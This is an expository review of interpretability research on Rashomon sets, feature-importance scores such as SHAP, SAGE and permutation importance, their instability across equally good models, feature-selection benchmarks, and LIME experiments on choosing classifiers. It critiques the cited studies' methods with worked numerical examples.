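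The second cloud came from what Ewald and colleagues call a CASHomon set, a Rashomon set that spans several types of model. For most data, they considered boosted trees, ordinary decision trees, neural networks, penalised linear models and two kinds of support vector machine, and they added sparse trees where the features were all yes-or-no. The set included models whose loss was at most 5% above that of the best model of any type. The feature with the cutoff at 0 mostly scored between 0.25 and 0.6 in this set, but nearly 0 or nearly 1 in most of the sparse trees, so an analyst who looked only at sparse trees would have missed the most common pattern.

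Comparing models of only one type can also set too low a standard for a good model. On the breast cancer and car evaluation data, no sparse tree predicted well enough to enter the CASHomon set. Those trees performed about equally well but worse than the alternatives, so we learn little about a choice between good models from their disagreements about feature importance.

To find the set, Ewald and colleagues drew 8,000 combinations of settings for each type of model. Training a model for every combination takes a lot of computation, so their algorithm fits a statistical model that predicts the loss from the settings. It then repeatedly trains a model with the combination that most reduces the uncertainty about which combination is best and which are within the margin.

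This approach finds only models that the learning algorithms would produce. It leaves out strange members of the class such as 11x1 − 10x2, which ordinary penalised regression would never choose. Someone comparing candidates for use may well prefer this narrower set, but the wider one is needed to bound what a secret model could be doing.

### How many good models does an analysis need?

Rashomon sets can be very large. According to Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, ten yes-or-no features and a depth of four can already give more than 10¹² trees. Their algorithm produces the trees from best to worst, so a user can stop after the first hundred. Earlier software required the user to guess a margin in advance, and too wide a margin could produce billions of trees.

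Arslan and colleagues asked whether the single best tree gives the same importance ranking as the best 10,000. They scored each feature by how much worse the best trees became when the algorithm built them without that feature. This is refitting importance, applied to a group of trees instead of one. They used 29 datasets and resampled each 20 times.

| Compared with the best 10,000 trees | Best tree alone | Best 100 trees |
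|---|---|---|
| Datasets where the top-five lists overlap by at least 0.8 | 19 of 29 | 26 of 29 |
| Datasets where the full rankings have a Kendall correlation of at least 0.7 | 5 of 29 | 17 of 29 |

The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of five that differ in one feature score 0.67. A Kendall correlation of 0.7 means that, without ties, 85% of pairs of features are in the same order in both rankings. The best tree is therefore usually a good guide to which features are near the top, but not to the order of the rest.

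These results are consistent with the wide spread that Ewald and colleagues found among sparse trees. When two features can replace each other, both have low refitting importance, whether we look at one tree or 10,000, but individual trees may still differ completely in which of the two they use.

Importance scores also change with the sample. To account for this, Jon Donnelly and others introduced the Rashomon Importance Distribution in 2023. The method draws many new samples from the data with replacement and finds the Rashomon set for each. For every threshold, it then calculates the average share of good models in which a feature's importance is below that threshold. The resulting distribution depends less on one sample than a range does.

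However, if 80% of the good trees rely on prior convictions, a training run doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of producing one that does. Learning algorithms don't pick trees from the set at random, and the 80% figure depends on how many slightly different trees happen to represent each pattern.

### Features that nobody recorded

All of these methods take the recorded features as given. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026) use data on loan defaults to show how much this can matter. When the share of an applicant's credit accounts with a balance was the only feature, its range of importance across good models was clearly above zero, but the range included zero after they added other features. An external risk estimate kept its importance as they added more features.

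Their method, UNIVERSE, is meant to bound the importance a feature would have if the missing features were available. We can write the true average outcome as g(x, u), where x is the recorded features and u is the missing ones. If we fix u at one value, g becomes a function of x alone, so it could be one of the models the analyst can search. If data on lung cancer didn't record smoking, for example, there would be one such function for smokers and another for non-smokers.

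The analyst then states a limit on the loss of each of these functions over the whole recorded dataset. If the limit is right and the class of models contains the functions, then the set of all models with a loss below the limit contains them too. To allow for a finite sample of n cases, the method raises the limit by

√[(Lmax − Lmin)² ln(C/δ) / (2n)],

where Lmin and Lmax are the smallest and largest possible losses, C is an upper bound on the number of models in the set, and δ is the accepted probability of missing one. With losses between 0 and 1, 10,000 cases, a million models and δ = 0.05, the increase is 0.03. Further adjustments allow for penalties on complex models, and for the fact that the recorded cases are a mixture of people with different values of u.

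The initial limit can't be determined from the data, so Donnelly and colleagues leave it to the analyst. They suggest that choosing a small value expresses a belief that most of the important information has been recorded. That interpretation works only if the outcome contains little noise. In the thermometer example, no model has a loss below 0.25, even when no information is missing.

UNIVERSE is useful for asking whether carrying a lighter would still matter if the records included smoking. It doesn't help much with choosing between two models when neither will have that information. If smokers' habits change, what matters is how much each model relies on lighters.

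### Do identical predictions get different explanations?

Thackshanaramana claims that even models with identical behaviour can get different explanations, and that the main cause is the type of model. The study used three kinds of boosted trees, a random forest and a logistic regression, all trained separately on each of 24 datasets with three random seeds. It compared the SHAP values for each pair of models on the test cases that all five put in the same class, which gave 93,510 comparisons.

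The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression. The models differed on at least one of their top three features in 76.8% of the comparisons, but on all three in only 8.0%.

On census data about income, for example, the boosted trees gave the most weight to marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression gave the most to education, sex and age. A fairness auditor who saw only the top features would notice sex in the logistic regression but not in the boosted trees. But the relationship feature has values such as "husband" and "wife", so the boosted trees could have been using much the same information.

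However, the models did not behave identically. They agreed on 68.3% of the test cases on average, and the study left out the rest. Even on the cases it kept, they agreed only on the yes-or-no label. A and B would pass the same kind of test. If both label a day "warm" when they predict a value above 0, they agree on 93% of days.

SHAP uses nothing about a model except its outputs, so two models that are the same function must have equal SHAP values if we compute them with the same method, background cases and output scale. Every disagreement in the study therefore came either from models that were different functions or from differences in how Thackshanaramana computed the values.

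Some of the difference may well have come from how the study computed the scores. It used TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. These methods can fill in missing features differently, and in model A that alone gave the unused x2 almost half the credit. Comparisons between two trees used only TreeSHAP, while comparisons between a tree and the logistic regression used both methods, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model type.

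Thackshanaramana repeated the analysis on five datasets with LIME, which treats all models the same way. The average correlation was 0.658 between trees and 0.580 between trees and the logistic regression, so the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana argues that LIME hides some real differences because it approximates every model by a linear one. That is plausible, but much of the original gap may also have come from using two versions of SHAP, and the five datasets may have been unusual.

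Output scale is another problem. A classifier's score can be a probability p or its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a logistic model starts from log-odds of −6, adds 3 if a patient has condition 1, and adds 1.5 if the patient has condition 2. Half of all patients have condition 1 and a tenth have condition 2, independently. For a patient with both, the SHAP values are:

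| Output | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Probability | 0.057 | 0.093 |

Thackshanaramana doesn't report which scale or which background cases the study used. By default, the usual software calculates scores on the log-odds scale for boosted trees and on the probability scale for random forests. If the study kept those defaults, the difference in scale could partly explain why the random forest agreed less with the boosted trees (about 0.6) than the boosted trees agreed with each other (just over 0.7).

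The models also differed in accuracy. XGBoost, one of the boosted tree models, averaged 82.7% on the test data, compared with 79.2% for the logistic regression, which therefore made 20% more errors. Under a margin like the 5% that Ewald and colleagues use, the logistic regression would often not count as equally good. The difference in explanations may partly reflect patterns that the trees learned and the logistic regression missed.

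To rule out random variation in training, Thackshanaramana trained XGBoost twice on the same data with different seeds. The correlation between the two runs was 1.000 on all 20 datasets. But the study used XGBoost's default settings, which train every tree on all the cases and features. The seed therefore has no effect, and the control should only be comparing a model with itself. The training of neural networks does depend on the seed, and their correlation with each other (0.552) was only slightly higher than with linear models or trees (0.509 each), so the type of model made little difference there.

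The study also includes a theorem that, if the features interact, the gap between types of model persists however much data there is. The proof is incomplete, because it shows that two tree models end up with the same SHAP values using only the fact that they give the same label to almost every case. The same argument would apply to a tree and a linear model, whose SHAP values must keep differing according to the theorem.

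The 35.4% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the same behaviour gets two explanations. It is also an imprecise average, because the results ranged from about 12% of comparisons on a banknote dataset with four features to 61% on a text dataset with 856. The study does support the more modest conclusion that choosing a type of model for its accuracy may also change which features influence its decisions. A cleaner test would use the same explainer, background and output scale throughout, and would compare only models with nearly equal losses and scores.

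Thackshanaramana also proposes a reliability score for individual explanations, which is the average rank correlation over all pairs of models for that case. The fifth model agreed with the other four 89.2% of the time when their score was above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. The cutoffs came from the same datasets, and Thackshanaramana calls the score a heuristic.

The score depends heavily on which models are compared. With four tree models and one linear model, six of the ten pairs are pairs of trees. If the trees agreed perfectly and the linear model's ranking had no correlation with theirs, the score would be 0.6, which counts as moderate agreement. A high score also doesn't mean that the explanation identifies a sensible reason, since five models that all detect the same watermark would agree very well.

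### Why no ranking fits every model

Caraker and colleagues approach the problem from the other side, and ask whether any ranking of features could suit all the good models at once. They define three properties:

- Faithful: the ranking puts xj above xk whenever xj has the higher importance in the model.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

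The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, one model gives the first feature more importance and another gives the second more. Under this assumption, no ranking has all three properties. A complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model, so the order is wrong for one of the models.

The result is correct, but it doesn't require completeness. A ranking that is faithful to both models and the same for both would have to put each feature above the other, which is impossible. Allowing ties doesn't help, because a tie isn't faithful to either model under this definition. Under Caraker and colleagues' assumption, no ranking can be both faithful to every model and stable, although they present the theorem as a choice of any two properties out of three.

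The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption, which holds if swapping the two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged and the class of models allows the swap. Every good model then has an equally good counterpart with the two importance scores exchanged. A strong correlation between the features isn't enough for the assumption to hold. The thermometers have a correlation of 0.9, but every linear model within 0.05 of A's loss ranks x1 above x2, because the importance of x1 is at least 0.55 and that of x2 is at most 0.45. The order can reverse only if the allowed difference in loss is more than about 0.055.

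Caraker and colleagues studied features with unequal effects, but their results are inconsistent. They trained boosted trees with different seeds on data where two features had a correlation of 0.9. In one experiment, the ranking of the two features differed in 48% of comparisons when their coefficients differed by 0.2. In another experiment with the same correlation and coefficient difference, the ranking never differed. They conclude from the second experiment that rankings change sharply from unstable to stable, but in the first experiment the instability declined gradually.

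Their explanation of why boosted trees are unstable is more useful. Each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. If the first tree happens to split on x1, it uses up much of the signal that x1 and x2 share, so later trees gain less by splitting on x2. For two equally useful features with correlation ρ, a simplified calculation predicts that the favoured one gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as the other. At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.3, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. In a random forest, each tree trains separately, so an advantage that one feature gains in a single tree should average out as the number of trees grows.

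Caraker and colleagues extend the theorem to model selection by replacing features with models and importance scores with validation losses. If two models have similar true losses, which one does better may depend on the validation sample. No ranking can then order every pair of models, stay the same across samples and agree with every sample. They conclude that users should average such models instead of selecting one.

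Users can still choose between models when different samples rank them differently, because the goal is to pick a model with a low expected loss. If model A has a lower expected loss than model B, A is the better model. A small validation sample can mislead users by favoring B, but testing on more cases will reveal that A is better. If the two models have equal expected losses, either is fine as far as the loss goes, and the user can decide on other grounds, such as which features each model relies on.

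### When one model will be deployed

To get a stable ranking, Caraker and colleagues use a method called DASH, which trains several models with different seeds and averages each feature's importance over them. In simulations with correlated features, retraining a single model reversed the order of a pair of features 16% to 19% of the time, and averaging over 25 models reduced this to 3% or 4%. The number of models needed depends on how close the features are. For two measurements of tumour size in a breast cancer dataset, their formula gives about 120.

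The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but it may not describe the deployed model at all. The average permutation importance of x2 over A and B is 0.225. Moving the second thermometer would not change A's loss and would raise B's by 0.45, so the average is wrong for both.

The average importance also doesn't describe a model that averages the original models' predictions, 0.75x1 + 0.25x2. That model has a loss of 0.26, and moving the second thermometer raises the loss by 0.11, half the average importance. This averaged model is a new candidate, so the user has to compute its importance scores separately.

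Caraker and colleagues give an example from lending. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons. If income is closely correlated with the debt-to-income ratio, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income and another a model that relies mainly on the ratio. They suggest that the lender cite both jointly. But if the deployed model uses only income, the ratio did not affect the refusal, and an applicant who pays off debts to improve it will get the same credit score from the model as before. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the single model's feature importance scores, with a warning, when someone needs to debug a deployed model. The same reasoning surely applies to an applicant who wants to know why that model refused a loan.

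The claim that fairness audits of correlated features amount to a coin flip holds when two auditors each retrain the model with their own seed. But if both examine the model that the lender uses, with the same method and enough cases, they should get the same answer.

A hospital that retrains its model every month will deploy many models over the years, and averaging importance scores over seeds indicates which features those models will tend to rely on. The average can also help the hospital choose a training procedure. If the ranking changes with every seed, the staff will have to check each new model separately.

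When only one model will be deployed, a set of good models is more useful as a list of candidates. Arslan and colleagues took the ten million most accurate decision trees for a dataset and computed, for each tree, the difference between two groups in the share of actual positives it identified. A user could then see how much accuracy they would give up for each gain in fairness, without training any model specifically for fairness.

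The thermometer example involves a similar choice. Suppose each thermometer has a 10% chance of being moved, and nobody moves both. A's expected loss is then 0.45 and B's is 0.40. A user who compared only A and B would miss the best linear model under these conditions, which is about 0.66x1 + 0.34x2. Its expected loss is 0.39, and its loss on the available data is 0.27, which puts it well inside the Rashomon set.

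## Can importance scores replace validation or pick the right features?

Ten-fold cross-validation is slow because the user trains every candidate model ten times. Someone tuning a random forest may have hundreds of candidates with different depths and leaf sizes, so this takes thousands of training runs. Fang and colleagues propose training each candidate once and choosing among them by an importance score. Their method applies only to models made of decision trees.

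### From a tree to a score

Each node of a decision tree has a value, which is the average outcome of the training cases that reach it. As a case moves from the first node (the root) to a leaf, the value changes at every split, and we can credit each change to the feature used for that split. The prediction is then

f(x) = c + contrib(x, 1) + … + contrib(x, K),

where c is the value at the root, K is the number of features and contrib(x, k) is the total credit of feature k for case x. Suppose the houses in a dataset have an average price of 200 (in thousands). Large houses average 260, and old houses among the large ones average 230. For a large, old house, the tree predicts 230 = 200 + 60 − 30, with 60 credited to floor area and −30 to age.

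Fang and colleagues give each feature the weight

weight(x, k) = [c + contrib(x, k)] / f(x),

and score the model by how much the weights differ:

score = Σ (weight − mean weight)² / (K × mean weight).

They state that the weights add up to 1, so the mean would be 1/K and the score would reduce to Σ (weight − 1/K)². The user picks the models with the lowest scores.

But the weights don't add up to 1. Every feature's weight includes the root value c, so the sum is 1 + (K − 1)c/f(x), which equals 1 only if c is zero or there is only one feature. For the house, the weights are 1.13 and 0.74, which add up to 1.87. The two versions of the score then differ greatly, at 0.04 and 0.45.

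Fang and colleagues also call the score a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, but their formula divides the variance by the mean. If the weights always added up to 1, this slip wouldn't affect which model is chosen, because every model would have the same mean weight and both formulas would rank the models in the same order.

Suppose we repair the method by measuring predictions from the root value, so that c is zero. The score is then the sum of the squared weights minus 1/K. It is 0 if every feature has the same weight, and 1 − 1/K if one feature has all the weight. The rule therefore ranks models higher when they spread the credit more evenly over the features.

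### Why even credit is a poor guide

Models A and B aren't trees, but we can treat the terms of their prediction formulas, x1 and (x1 + x2)/2, as contributions. If both thermometers read 1, both models predict 1. A's weights are 1 and 0, so its score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. B's weights are both 0.5, so its score is 0. The rule picks B, which has the higher loss even before anyone moves the second thermometer. B scores lower whenever the two readings have the same sign, which happens on about 86% of days.

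(Fang and colleagues at one point describe K as the number of features used in the model. If K leaves out unused features, A also scores 0 and the rule can't separate the two.)

More fundamentally, the formula contains neither the outcome nor the loss, although Fang and colleagues say that their method takes training accuracy into account. The model that predicts −x1 has the same weights as A and the same score of 0.5, but its loss is 4.25, while A's is 0.25.

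The formula also covers only one case at a time, and the paper doesn't give a rule for combining cases. A plain average would fail for B, because its scores become very large when its predictions are close to zero. For example, if x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.9, B predicts 0.05, so its weights are 10 and −9 and its score is 180.5. Such cases are rare, but their scores are large enough to make B's average over all days infinite.

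Low scores could still correlate with high accuracy among the candidate models for a particular dataset. A tree with a single split assigns all the importance to one feature and usually predicts badly, while a deeper tree uses more features. The score is then probably a rough measure of depth, so choosing models by low scores would also favour trees that are too deep, which is the error validation is supposed to catch.

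### What the experiment found

Fang and colleagues compared their score with ten-fold cross-validation on five datasets, which had 150 to 5,000 cases and 4 to 13 features. They tuned five tree methods on each dataset, picked the best three models by each criterion, and averaged those models' accuracy on the test data. The table shows how often the new score led to higher, lower or equal accuracy.

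| Dataset | Higher | Lower | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Iris | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Bank loans | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wine | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 9 | 8 |

The average difference over the 25 comparisons is 0.03 percentage points. On the iris data, all the selected models classified every test case correctly, so those five ties don't show which score is better. The new score did best on the wine data, but the wine test set has only about 54 cases. Three models make 162 predictions on it, so one prediction changes the accuracy by 0.6 points, and the three wins there are differences of one, one and two predictions.

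The new method ran 2.4 to 90 times as fast as cross-validation. It trains each model once instead of ten times, which should make it roughly ten times as fast. For XGBoost, it was 39 to 90 times as fast, so the two procedures must have differed in some other way too.

The results don't support Fang and colleagues' conclusion that users can safely replace cross-validation with their score in the vast majority of cases. Fang and colleagues decided that low scores are better by plotting scores against test accuracy. Four of the five datasets in the table also appear in those plots, so the rule was tested on test data already used to choose it.

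The experiment also doesn't test the obvious alternative of training each candidate once and comparing them on a single validation set. This takes about as long as the new method and measures accuracy directly. A random choice among the tuned candidates would have been another useful comparison, because it might have done almost as well on such easy data. A title search of the preprint server arXiv finds no replication or later use of the score, though that is a weak check.

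Scores that do use the outcome can't replace validation either. Users need the model's loss on held-out data to compute permutation importance properly, and SAGE values add up to the model's improvement in loss, so users have already validated the model by the time they have either score.

### Dropping the features at the bottom

People choose features by their importance rank much more often than they choose models by an importance score. Keeping only the top few features assumes that the highest-scoring individual features also make the best set, which is often false when features carry overlapping information.

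Let's add a third feature to the thermometer data. Let x3 be independent of both thermometers, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

Y = x1 + 0.5x3 + e.

The lowest possible loss is still 0.25. The best single feature is x1, with a loss of 0.50, and the best pair is x1 and x3, with a loss of 0.25. The table shows the result of ranking the features by each of three scores, computed for the best possible model.

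| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 | Loss with the top feature | Loss with the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Conditional SAGE | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Permutation | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Refitting importance ranks x3 first because a model refitted without x1 can use x2 instead. Conditional SAGE ranks x2 second because x2 would be useful without x1. Permutation importance gets both choices right here, but only because this model gives x2 no weight.

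Now suppose there are two identical thermometers. Both have a refitting score of zero, so a user who drops every feature with a zero score raises the loss from 0.25 to 1.25. Permutation importance can fail in the same way. If the model averages three identical thermometers, each has a permutation importance of 0.22, less than half that of x3. A user who keeps only x3 again gets a loss of 1.25.

The remedy is to remove one feature at a time and recompute the scores after each removal. Once only one thermometer is left, its refitting importance rises to 1, so the user knows to keep it. But this takes many more training runs, especially with refitting importance.

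Parr and colleagues found a similar problem in data on bulldozer auctions. They ranked the features by several scores that depend on a fitted model, and by their own score, which they compute directly from the data. For each ranking, they then trained a random forest on only the top feature. The features chosen by the model-based scores gave about twice the validation error of the one chosen by their method. A feature's importance in a model with dozens of other features is weak evidence of how well it predicts alone.

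### Shapley values and feature selection

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) use toy examples in *Shapley values for feature selection* to argue that the conditions behind Shapley values can work against feature selection. For example, the symmetry condition gives two identical thermometers equal credit. Equal credit is fair to players in a game, but someone choosing features wants only one of the two thermometers.

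With three identical thermometers and x3, each thermometer has a conditional SAGE value of 0.33 and x3 has 0.25. A user who keeps the top three features gets three copies of the same reading and a loss of 0.50. Keeping one thermometer and x3 would reduce the loss to 0.25 with only two features.

A related problem is that averaging over all orders makes a feature's score depend on every possible submodel. *Feature Importance* (2023) objects that it isn't clear why the score should. To select features, a user needs to know how much each one adds to the set they will keep.

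A feature can have a SHAP value of zero in every case and still be unsafe to drop, even if the user only wants to reproduce the model's own predictions. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show this for the marginal version of SHAP in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. They constructed their examples with an optimisation program, but a small table is enough to show the problem.

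Let x1 and x2 take the values 0 to 3. In the data, x2 always equals x1 or the next value up, with 0 following 3, and all eight of these combinations are equally common. The model makes these predictions, with brackets around combinations that never occur:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 | x2 = 2 | x2 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | −1 | −1 | (3) | (3) |
| x1 = 1 | (−3) | 1 | 1 | (−3) |
| x1 = 2 | (3) | (3) | −1 | −1 |
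| x1 = 3 | 1 | (−3) | (−3) | 1 |

On real cases, the prediction depends only on whether x1 is odd or even. In the case x1 = 0, x2 = 0, the model predicts −1, and its average prediction over the whole table is 0. The average prediction is 1 if we know only x1, and 0 if we know only x2. So x1 adds 1 if it is added first and −1 if it is added second, which gives it a SHAP value of 0. Its SHAP value is 0 in all eight real cases, and x2 gets all the credit. A user who drops x1 and keeps x2 keeps a feature that gives no information about the model's predictions on real cases.

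Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a simple change fixes this. The user shuffles every column of the data separately, computes the SHAP values for the shuffled cases, and averages their absolute values. In the example, x1 then scores 1 instead of 0. If a feature's new score is zero, the model's predictions don't depend on it, and if the score is small, dropping the feature has only a small effect. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, the usual approximation, however inaccurate it is.

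Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a model that hides a feature this neatly, so the example is more of a warning than a description of typical models. The guarantee also holds in only one direction. A high score doesn't mean the user needs the feature, since the model may depend on one of several copies.

### Do selected features match the true ones?

In simulations, researchers know which features affect the outcome, so they can check whether the scores identify them. In *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*, Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021) generated outcomes from a small decision tree that used three of six features. They compared four sets of scores: impurity importance from an ordinary decision tree (CART), Optimal Trees and XGBoost, and average SHAP values for the XGBoost model. CART chooses one split at a time, while Optimal Trees chooses all of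 a tree's splits together.

The table shows each feature's share of the total importance with 5,000 cases and the higher of two noise levels, averaged over 2,000 runs.

| Feature | Optimal Trees | CART | XGBoost | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three irrelevant features, together | 0.05% | 0.1% | 10% | 32% |
| x4 | 10% | 10% | 4% | 15% |
| x5 | 11% | 11% | 5% | 11% |
| x6 | 79% | 79% | 81% | 42% |

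Dunn and colleagues conclude that XGBoost is ineffective for feature selection, with or without SHAP. But even in the SHAP column, the three relevant features have the highest averages. Each irrelevant feature has about 10.6% of the total, just below x5's 11.5%, so the order could easily reverse in a single run.

Part of the apparent error comes from their standard. They say the correct shares for x4, x5 and x6 are 10%, 10% and 80%, roughly the shares of the variance that a correct tree removes. SHAP uses absolute differences, not squared ones. For the true function, its shares would be about 15%, 16% and 69%, so even a perfect SHAP calculation would have looked wrong.

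The importance assigned to irrelevant features is a problem for someone selecting features. It may still accurately describe the XGBoost model, which had probably fitted some of the noise and so depended on those features. Someone choosing between models would want to know about that dependence.

Two further experiments used random trees that split on three of seven features. Optimal Trees again gave the least importance to the four irrelevant features, and its accuracy with 5,000 cases was almost the same as XGBoost's (99.84% and 99.81%). When the features had different numbers of distinct values, *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection* reports accuracies of 99.93% and 99.90%, and CART needed more data to recognise the irrelevant features. In all three experiments the true model was a decision tree, which favours methods that fit a single tree. The three researchers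 also work for Interpretable AI, which sells software for Optimal Trees. They didn't retrain any model on the selected features, so the experiments don't show how much the selection errors would harm a retrained model.

### Benchmarks on real data

Benchmarks on real data do retrain the models, though nobody knows which features are relevant. In the largest, *SelectArena*, Schäfer, Matus and colleagues (2026) compared 15 selection methods on 71 datasets. For each dataset, they tried keeping five different numbers of features, and trained five types of model on each selection.

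A random forest's built-in importance score, despite its known biases, and the F-test were both among the best selection methods for prediction. The F-test measures each feature's linear association with the outcome separately and takes almost no time. It also scored highest on stability (it picked similar features when Schäfer and colleagues resampled the data) and on validity (it rejected artificial noise features), while the forest's score was worse on both. The choice of selection method affected performance much more than the choice of model did.

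The validity test is easy for the F-test because the artificial features were independent of everything else. It doesn't check how the F-test handles features like the second thermometer, which are correlated with the outcome but add no new information. The F-test would rank that thermometer highly, and it would miss a pair of features that matter only in combination.

Results for a dataset on superconductors suggest how overlap between features can hurt. When the methods could keep only a sixth of the features, the typical prediction error was 9.75 for features picked at random and 9.71 for the forest's top features. The F-test did worse than random, at 10.0. Mutual information, which measures any kind of association between a single feature and the outcome, did worse still, at 10.7.

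A method called mRMR starts from mutual information but subtracts the overlap with features already chosen. For a candidate xk, its score is

I(xk, Y) − average of I(xk, xj) over the chosen features xj,

where I is mutual information. Its error was 9.74, so allowing for overlap brought the error back to the level of a random choice. This is only one dataset, though, and plain mutual information was among the best methods over all 71.

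Refitting importance and the other methods that search by repeated training ranked near the bottom. Schäfer and colleagues gave every method one hour and, if it ran out of time, filled the remaining places with random features. This happened in up to 47% of runs for backward elimination, which removes one feature at a time. The results show that these methods are impractical with an hour's computation, but they don't show that the methods select poor features when they finish.

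Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, added three types of extra features to 12 real datasets: pure noise, noisy copies of existing features, and products of two existing features. All the selection methods chose fewer of the pure noise features than of the other two types. Their rankings agreed most when the extra features were pure noise and least when they were products, which overlap with the original features but can also be useful.

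Removing pure noise helped. When half the features were noise, a simple neural network classified 53.8% of cases correctly on a dataset of eye movements, and 59.0% after selection by XGBoost's importance score. When the extra features were noisy copies or products of the original ones, Cherepanova and colleagues' own method, Deep Lasso, performed best. It penalises a neural network during training if the network's loss is sensitive to many features.

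Two smaller comparisons include permutation importance. *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs* (2025) compared four feature rankings on 15 datasets, using the top five features from each. Counting ties, permutation importance gave the best accuracy on eight datasets, a new score proposed in the paper on seven, impurity importance on one and SHAP on none. But permutation importance gave the most stable ranking on only one dataset, so a user who splits the data differently may well get different features that predict about as well.

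*Strategic inputs* (2025) kept the top 80% of features by permutation importance or by a score related to Shapley values. On classification tasks, accuracy fell by less than 4% on average. That loss may be acceptable if the dropped measurements are expensive. But if many of the features overlap, dropping a random fifth of them might not lower accuracy any more than that.

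## Do people choose better models when they see what the models use?

Dropping the bottom half of a ranking takes no knowledge of what the features are, but choosing a model by inspection does. The user looks at what each candidate relies on and rejects the one whose reasons look wrong. The argument for doing this has three premises:

- The importance score shows what the model relies on.
- The person can tell good reliance from bad.
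- Models with good reliance perform better in use.

If all three are true, people can pick the better of two models even when their validation losses are equal. If any is false, people may pick the worse model and feel more confident in their choice.

### How LIME explains a prediction

The founding evidence comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who tested the idea with LIME. To explain a classifier's prediction for one newsgroup post, LIME makes thousands of copies of the post with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear function g that minimises

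Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]².

Here z is a copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words remain. f(z) is the classifier's probability for one class, and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. LIME limits g to a few words (six or ten in these experiments), and each word's coefficient is its weight. If deleting "Posting" lowers the probability of atheism by about 0.2, whatever other words are missing, then "Posting" gets a weight of about 0.2.

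To judge a whole classifier, people need to see several explanations, but they won't read hundreds. A companion method, SP-LIME, chooses which posts to show. It scores each word's overall importance as the square root of its total absolute weight over all posts. It then repeatedly adds the post whose explanation contains the most important set of words not yet covered, measured by their total importance, so that people don't keep seeing the same few words.

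Ribeiro and colleagues checked whether LIME finds the words that a classifier uses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews and let them use at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words each model used. LIME found more than 90% of these words on average. But these models are simple enough to read directly, so this is weak evidence about the complicated models for which people need LIME.

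### Choosing between classifiers with LIME

The first selection experiment used simulated people. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to the product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of the reviews in each class. A classifier that used only one of these features would get 55% of the validation reviews right and 50% of the test reviews.

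They then trained random forests until they had pairs whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. The simulated person looked at some explanations from the validation data, marked any artificial features as untrustworthy, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on the marked features. Across 800 runs, the simulated person picked the better forest most reliably with SP-LIME. In *Contextual Local Explanation for Black Box Classifiers*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation with a variant of LIME that also weights pairs of words. The variant did about as well as LIME.

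In this simulation, two of the premises are true by construction. The simulated person always recognises an artificial feature, and the artificial features are what changes between validation and test. The experiment therefore tests only whether the explanations reveal a model's reliance on these features.

The experiment with real people used the classifiers for posts about Christianity and atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one on the original posts and another after removing by hand many features that wouldn't generalise. To see how the two would do in practice, they collected 819 web pages about each subject.

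| | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A user who went by held-out accuracy would choose the original classifier, which did little better than guessing on the web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people who knew something about religion but weren't machine learning experts, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw both classifiers' explanations side by side, for at most six posts with at most six words each, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. Four groups of 100 people saw explanations from either LIME or a simpler method, for posts chosen either by SP-LIME's procedure or at random. All four groups were good at picking the cleaned classifier, and the group that saw LIME's explanations for posts chosen by SP-LIME's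 procedure did best.

This is a success, because people without technical training avoided a mistake that the usual procedure would have led to. But all 400 people judged the same pair of classifiers, so the experiment is good evidence about how people judge that pair, and much weaker evidence about how often inspection works. The task was also easy in one respect, because somebody had already removed the bad words from one classifier, and most people can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

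People could also improve the bad classifier. Ten people each marked words to delete, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier separately for each person. Five new people then did the same for each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more for each of the next fifty. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, and accuracy on the web pages rose even though none of the participants had seen those pages. People largely agreed on what to delete. Of the roughly 200 words marked, 174 were marked by at least half of the participants.

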